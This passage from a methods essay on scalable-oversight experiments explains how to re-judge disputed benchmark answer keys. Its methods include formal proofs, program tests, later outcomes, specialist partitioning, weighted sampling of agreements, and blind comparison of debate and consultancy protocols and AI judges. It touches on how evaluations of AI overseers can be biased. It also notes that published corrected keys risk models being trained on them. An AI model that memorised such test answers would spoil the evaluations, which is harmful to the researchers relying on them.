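A person still has to decide whether the statement in the proof matches the question. For the pyramid problem, the statement would have to specify whether the shapes were solid and whether one could go inside the other, which people argued about after ETS changed the key. Comparing a question with a formal statement is usually much easier than solving the problem, so this method could work for mathematics problems well beyond experts' ability. It can't settle whether a physical theory applies to a real experiment or whether a treatment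 is safe.

Running a program can expose a mistake in a similar way. If the question asks for a function that sorts any list of numbers, and an overseer supplies a list on which the keyed solution fails, anyone can confirm the failure. Passing a set of tests is weaker evidence, because the program may still fail on an untested input. The adjudicator also needs to write new tests from the question, because OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench found that the existing ones could reject correct programs. If the overseer's model writes the new tests, its misunderstandings may appear in both the program and the tests.

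Kwon avoided some of these problems by planting the defects. Kwon had a clean copy of seven of the eight pieces of code, so comparing the two versions showed where the defect was, whatever the AI reviewers said. This works even if the reviewer is much better at programming than the experimenter. But the comparison shows only the planted defect, so if an overseer found another real bug, someone would have to rule on it separately.

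### Waiting for later events

If a question is about the future, the experimenters can sometimes wait for the answer. If an overseer predicts that a bridge will need repairs within two years, even an adjudicator who knows far less about bridges can later check the maintenance record. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, a systematic review, suggests comparing a panel's diagnoses with what happens to the patients later.

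However, a later event may measure something different from what the test is meant to measure. Two of the dental studies that Alkhattab and Bokhary reviewed labeled X-rays by the outcome of treatment three or nine years later. Those labels did not depend on anyone's reading of the X-ray, but they tested whether the AI could predict recovery rather than detect disease. The length of follow-up also matters. Pavlou and colleagues cite a review of early scans for multiple sclerosis in which studies with shorter follow-up tended to overstate how many cases the scans detected.

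The overseer's answer must also not influence the outcome. The pilot study of memory disorders warns that if doctors use a biomarker test to diagnose patients years later, their diagnosis is not an independent check on that biomarker. In an oversight experiment, a patient may recover because a doctor followed the overseer's advice, or avoid an illness because the doctor acted on a warning. Later events are most useful for judging forecasts that nobody acts on. They can't settle questions about the past unless new evidence turns up.

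### Splitting the question among specialists

When a question crosses several fields, perhaps no expert can answer it, but each may be able to rule something out. A heart specialist, for example, might be able to say that a patient's illness is not a heart condition without knowing what it is. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) propose assigning one specialist to each option. For every question, the experimenters pick one of them at random and ask whether the answer is the option in that person's field.

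If the specialist says no, the experimenters check whether the overseer avoided the rejected option. On a question with K options, a wrong answer will usually avoid it by luck, so they have to correct for this. If q is the share of these questions on which the overseer avoids the rejected option, then:

estimated accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options, an overseer who avoids the rejected one 95% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.95 − 2, or 85%. But at a true accuracy of 80%, this method needs three and a half times as many rejections as ordinary answers for the same precision, according to Yin and colleagues' formula.

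The method assumes that the specialists' rejections are correct, and the correction magnifies any mistakes. Suppose each question has four options and 2% of the rejections rule out the right answer. An overseer who is always right then avoids the rejected option on only 98% of questions, and the method estimates their accuracy at 94%. Each wrong rejection therefore lowers a perfect overseer's score three times as much as a wrong answer in an ordinary key would.

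An adjudicator could also settle a single dispute by asking one specialist about the key's answer and another about the overseer's. This isn't the random selection the formula requires, but it may resolve the item if one specialist can confidently reject an answer. It can work even if the overseer knows more than either specialist about the question as a whole, as long as the decisive objection lies within one specialist's field. But if both answers are treatments for the same heart condition and the available heart specialists can't tell which is better, dividing the question won't help.

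## How can disputed answers be re-judged with less bias?

Even a perfect adjudicator will produce a misleading score if the experimenters send the wrong items for review. Which items to send depends on what they want to know. To estimate how often one overseer is right, they need rulings on some answers nobody disputed. To learn which of two protocols is better, they need rulings only on items where the protocols gave different answers.

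### Estimating one overseer's accuracy

The FDA rejects discrepant resolution but accepts a similar method. Researchers retest every patient on whom the two tests disagree, plus a random sample of those on whom they agree, and then adjust the estimates for the sampling. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a hypothetical 3,000 patients. They sort the patients into four groups by their results on the two tests and retest 200 from each group with a resolver test assumed to be always correct. They then multiply the share of each sample that has the condition by the size of the group to estimate how many people in the group have it.

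| New test | Reference test | Patients | Retested | Of those, have the condition | Estimate for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 1,800 | 200 | 190 | 1,710 |
| Positive | Negative | 600 | 200 | 80 | 240 |
| Negative | Positive | 200 | 200 | 30 | 30 |
| Negative | Negative | 400 | 200 | 30 | 60 |

The new test finds 1,800 of the 2,000 patients who have the condition according to the reference test, a sensitivity of 90%. The retests suggest that 2,040 patients have the condition and that the new test finds 1,950 of them, or 95.6%. Discrepant resolution would also have used 800 retests, one for each patient with conflicting results, but it would have estimated the sensitivity at 98.6%. It would have counted as healthy the 60 patients whom both tests missed.

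Hawkins and colleagues put the margin of error at ±1.4 points. They calculate that checking the new test directly against the resolver would have taken about 1,450 retests to reach the same precision. Their method needed fewer retests because it sorted the patients into groups first, and most people within a group have the same status.

An oversight experiment that measures only accuracy needs just two groups, the items on which the overseer disagrees with the key and those on which they agree:

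estimated accuracy = (upheld dissents + agreements × share of sampled agreements upheld) / all items

In the running example, protocol A's overseer disagrees with the key on 156 of 1,000 items, and a perfect adjudicator upholds 64 of these dissents. Suppose the adjudicator also reviews a random 200 of the 844 agreements and finds that the overseer and the key are both wrong on four, or 2%. A's estimated accuracy is then (64 + 844 × 0.98) / 1,000, or 89.1%, and its true accuracy is 89.2%. Scoring against the key alone gave 84.4%, and re-judging only the dissents gave 90.8%. The rulings also imply that the key is wrong on about 81 items (the 64 upheld dissents plus 2% of the 844 agreements), close to the actual 80.

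The weights are essential because dissents make up 44% of the 356 reviewed items but only 16% of the test. An experimenter who pooled the rulings without weighting them would conclude that A is right 73% of the time.

The adjudicator reviewed every dissent, so the sampling error comes entirely from the agreements. The standard error is about 0.8 points, roughly half of what a simple random sample of 356 items would give. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 86.5% to 90.3%, and is asymmetric because the review found so few mistakes.

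### What the sample of agreements costs

More than half of the adjudicator's work in this example goes on answers that nearly always turn out to be right, but checking only a few of them could miss many mistakes. Kwon points out that finding no disagreements in 40 items is still consistent with a disagreement rate of about 7%. If an adjudicator reviewed 40 of A's agreements and found nothing wrong, there could still be about 60 shared mistakes, or six percentage points of accuracy.

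Having AI models check the agreements instead may be unreliable. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026), a study of AI systems that classify administrative texts, explains that if some texts are harder than others, models will be wrong together far more often than their separate error rates suggest. The researchers therefore used agreement between models only as a clue and based the estimate itself on a human-checked sample.

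Models can still help to choose the sample. Suppose a model flags 44 of A's 844 agreements as doubtful, and these contain 12 of the 16 shared mistakes. If the adjudicator reviews all 44 and a random 156 of the rest, the standard error is under 0.5 points, compared with about 0.8 for 200 agreements chosen at random. If the model misses the same mistakes as the overseer, its flags will save little work, but they won't bias the estimate as long as every agreement has a known chance of selection.

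Random sampling also doesn't depend on someone being willing to complain. After the TREC appeals, Webber, Oard and colleagues (2010), in *Assessor error in stratified evaluation*, proposed giving a sample of the reviewers' labels an authoritative check and using the results to estimate the error rates.

The adjudicator can still make mistakes, and the weights magnify some of them. Each sampled agreement stands for about four others, so one wrong ruling on an agreement moves A's estimate by 0.4 points, compared with 0.1 for a wrong ruling on a dissent. The experimenters can at least mix the agreements in with the dissents without labeling them, because an adjudicator who knows that every item is in dispute has a reason to expect mistakes in the key.

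### A weighted sample of customer-service tasks

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) used this kind of sampling on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests from simulated customers of an airline or a shop. The benchmark's key is the expected final state of the company's database. Im ran 2,160 episodes and scored each with the key, an AI judge that read the transcript, and two other automatic methods. Two people then labeled 120 episodes without seeing the key or the scores.

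Im divided the episodes by company, by the safeguards placed on the agent and by which scoring methods disagreed, then drew some from each group. Each sampled episode is weighted by the number of episodes it represents, and the weights add up to 2,160. Rare kinds of disagreement therefore appear in the sample without dominating the estimates.

The key matched the human labels on whether the agent had handled the request correctly in an estimated 81.8% of episodes. It wrongly failed the agent in 11.2% and wrongly passed it in 7.0%. These figures imply that the agents succeeded about 57% of the time, compared with 53% under the key. Re-judging only the recorded failures would have raised the measured success rate to about 64%, because nobody would have found the wrong passes.

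The AI judge agreed with the key on only 56.2% of all episodes and with the people on an estimated 58.4%, so most of its disagreements with the key were evidently its own mistakes.

A sample of 120 episodes takes little work to label but gives imprecise estimates. The 95% interval for the 81.8% figure runs from 75.0% to 88.2%. The two labelers, Im and a colleague, disagreed about at least one label on 62 of the 120 episodes. They settled these disagreements in a meeting but kept a record of their original labels. Im repeated the analysis using only labels on which the two had agreed independently, and the main conclusions held.

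The exception was whether the agent had complied with company policy. The labelers agreed on only 65% of episodes at first, and on 74% after meeting to clarify the question and judging again. Always answering "compliant" would have matched the final labels at least as often as any of the four scoring methods did. Weights can correct for how the experimenters chose the items, but they can't correct for two careful people understanding the question differently.

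Some test builders select items by disagreement but can't correct for it as neatly. For *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a test of inferring speakers' attributes from text in several languages, the researchers deliberately picked many texts on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed with the original labels. People then relabeled the texts, and the researchers tested Claude on them. The first annotators didn't see Claude's answers, people made the final decisions, and the researchers tested other models too. They still advise caution about Claude's scores because its answers helped determine which texts are in the test.

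### Comparing two protocols

Comparing two protocols requires rulings only on the items where their answers differ, because an item on which they agree adds the same amount to both scores. Experimenters can set the key aside and ask an adjudicator to decide the items that differ. The adjudicator sees the two answers in random order, without learning which protocol produced which or which one is in the key.

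In the running example, the two overseers differ on about 208 of the 1,000 items if they err independently. A is right on about 119 of these and B on about 89. The difference of about 31 items gives A's true lead of 3.1 points. Reviewing every item on which either overseer disagreed with the key would give the same lead but take about 235 rulings.

Reducing the adjudicator's work further is harder. If the adjudicator rules on a random 100 of the 208 items, the standard error is about 1.5 points, half the lead. As with shared appeals, the experimenters need answers to every item under both protocols, and they don't learn how accurate either protocol is.

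Debate transcripts are easy to tell from consultancy transcripts, so hiding the source may mean showing the adjudicator only the answers. The adjudicator will then sometimes miss a point that a debater raised. If the adjudicator errs on one item in ten, regardless of which overseer is right, A still leads, but by 2.5 points instead of 3.1. An adjudicator who tends to make the same mistakes as the experts is a bigger problem, because those mistakes favor B even when the adjudicator can't see the key.

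### GPT-6 against a cheaper judge

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI judges in a similar way. JEV is a fast, cheap model that returns a verdict and probabilities but no reasoning. The other judge, GPT-6 Astra, cost 277 times as much per judgment. The full study used several thousand items, of which humans reviewed 990. These included 400 from RewardBench and 350 from JudgeBench, where the judge picks the better of two responses, and 240 from HaluEval, where the judge decides whether the supplied evidence supports an answer.

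A member of the research team reviewed 183 items:

- all 108 on which exactly one of the two judges matched the benchmark's label
- all 55 on which neither did
- 20 controls on which both did

The reviewer saw the question, the responses and any evidence, but not the label, the judges' verdicts or the item's group. A fixed procedure shuffled the order of paired responses. The reviewer could use reference works, calculators and code, but no AI assistant. The reviewer could also rule that both responses were acceptable, that neither was, or that the question could not be decided. Li and colleagues count all three of these rulings as indecisive.

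The table gives the rulings on the 108 items that the judges answered differently. A negative gap means JEV was less accurate than GPT-6.

| Benchmark | Items | For JEV | For GPT-6 | Indecisive | Gap by original labels | Gap by human rulings (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 29 | 5 | 17 | 7 | −1.3 points | −3.0 (−5.3 to −0.8) |
| JudgeBench | 69 | 1 | 57 | 11 | −14.6 | −16.0 (−20.0 to −12.3) |
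| HaluEval | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0 | +0.8 | −2.5 (−5.0 to −0.4) |

GPT-6 gained on all three benchmarks, and on HaluEval the ranking reversed. But that reversal depends on only ten items, and GPT-6 already led by 1.1 points under the original labels on the full set of 3,000 HaluEval judgments.

HaluEval also shows why a comparison of two judges can ignore items on which they gave the same answer. Both judges contradicted the label on 26 of the 240 items, and the human rulings supported them on 24. Correcting those 24 labels raised each judge's score by ten points, so the gap between them stayed the same. With all the rulings applied, JEV's score rose from 87.5% to 95.8% and GPT-6's from 86.7% to 98.3%.

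Those final scores are less certain than the gap. Both judges matched the label on the other 204 HaluEval items, and the reviewer checked only six of these. All six labels were correct, but six items are too few to rule out many shared mistakes, each of which would lower both scores. Across the three benchmarks, the rulings confirmed 18 of the 20 controls and were indecisive on the other two. Li and colleagues present the corrected scores as a sensitivity analysis.

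The review also departed from its protocol, which called for a second person to judge all 183 items. An AI model, Claude Fable 5.1, did so instead. One of the authors decided the 39 items on which the model and the human reviewer disagreed. The human reviewer's ruling stood on the rest, so any mistake the reviewer and the model shared could not be corrected. The review's own check therefore had the same weakness as discrepant resolution. The reviewer and the model agreed on only 58% of the RewardBench items, compared with 84% for JudgeBench and 93% for HaluEval, so the RewardBench result is the least secure.

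Li and colleagues acknowledge most of this. Their reviewers were members of the team, and the author who settled the 39 items had already seen the overall results. These problems seem very unlikely to change the conclusion on JudgeBench, where the rulings went 57 to 1.

### Deleting items and other shortcuts

In the running example, dropping the faulty items that a review finds restores the false ranking, even though dropping them seems neutral. If both overseers can appeal and the adjudicator is perfect, the review finds about 69 of the 80 miskeyed items. The table compares three ways to treat the items it finds.

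| Treatment of the 69 items | Protocol A | Protocol B | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the key | 90.3% | 87.2% | A by 3.1 points |
| Delete them | 90.1% | 91.1% | B by 1.0 |
| Accept either answer | 90.8% | 91.7% | B by 0.9 |
| *True accuracy* | 89.2% | 86.1% | A by 3.1 |

Protocol A is better because its overseer recognizes the experts' mistakes, but deleting the disputed items removes the evidence of this. Accepting either answer gives the same scores as letting each overseer appeal only for their own score.

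Accepting either answer is fair when a question has two defensible readings, and dropping the question is appropriate when it has no defensible answer, because it can't measure accuracy. But someone has to establish that the question is ambiguous instead of inferring it from the dispute. The FDA warns that leaving out hard-to-diagnose cases makes a test look better than it will be in practice, and disputed items are likely to be among the hardest.

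Letting adjudicators call an answer "arguable" is more honest than forcing a ruling, but they use the option at very different rates. Grossman and Cormack called about 5% of the overturned TREC labels arguable. In Li and colleagues' study, 36 of 183 rulings (20%) were indecisive. In Im's study, labelers could leave a disagreement unresolved but never did. An adjudicator who can't follow an expert-level argument may also call the item arguable, which takes credit away from a correct dissent.

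The indecisive category can also affect one side more than the other. On JudgeBench, the original labels favored JEV on 9 of the disputed items and GPT-6 on 60. Seven of JEV's 9 turned out to be indecisive, compared with 4 of GPT-6's 60.

For test results that are neither positive nor negative, the FDA suggests calculating the scores twice, once counting them all as positive and once as negative. The same approach works for arguable items. If all 11 indecisive JudgeBench items went to JEV, it would trail GPT-6 by 12.9 points, and if they all went to GPT-6, it would trail by 19.1. On RewardBench, JEV would trail by 1.3 to 4.8 points. GPT-6 therefore leads on both benchmarks however the indecisive items are scored. When the range includes zero, the experiment hasn't settled which protocol is better. Deleting the arguable items would give a single number but hide that uncertainty.

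### What to publish

A reader should be able to recalculate the result under different rules. That requires the original score as well as the revised one, and a table of how the overseer, the key and the adjudicator compare. For protocol A it would look like this:

| Overseer and key | Items | Reviewed | Overseer right | Overseer wrong | Arguable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagree | 156 | 156 | 64 | 92 | 0 |
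| Agree | 844 | 200 | 196 | 4 | 0 |

A reader can use these two rows to calculate the score against the key (84.4%), the score after re-judging only the dissents (90.8%) and the weighted estimate (89.1%). If questions have three or more options, the table needs another column for disagreements in which neither side was right. A comparison of protocols needs a similar table for the items they answered differently.

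The FDA also asks for fractions beside the percentages, confidence intervals, and counts of the cases planned, tested and left out. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends keeping each rater's original label, the adjudicated label and the version of the guidelines used at the time. If the sample was not a simple random one, readers also need each item's chance of selection, which *Counting Under Disagreement* released with its labels. Publishing all this takes some work, and it risks developers later training models on the corrected answers.

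The experimenters should write down the review rules before they see any scores. The rules should cover which items go to review, how many agreements to sample, what the adjudicator sees, when an item counts as arguable and who settles disagreements between adjudicators. Without preset rules, someone who prefers protocol A can keep looking for faults in the key until A is ahead and then stop, perhaps without noticing the bias.

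Fixed rules are awkward when an unforeseen case comes up. At their final meeting, the labelers in Im's study had to decide how to label episodes in which a customer confirmed a request and then ended the conversation before the agent could act. They added a rule, applied it to all seven such episodes and recorded a reason for each. Li and colleagues also recorded their switch from a second human reviewer to an AI model. Such changes can still bias the results, but recording them lets readers rescore the affected items and check whether the conclusion holds.
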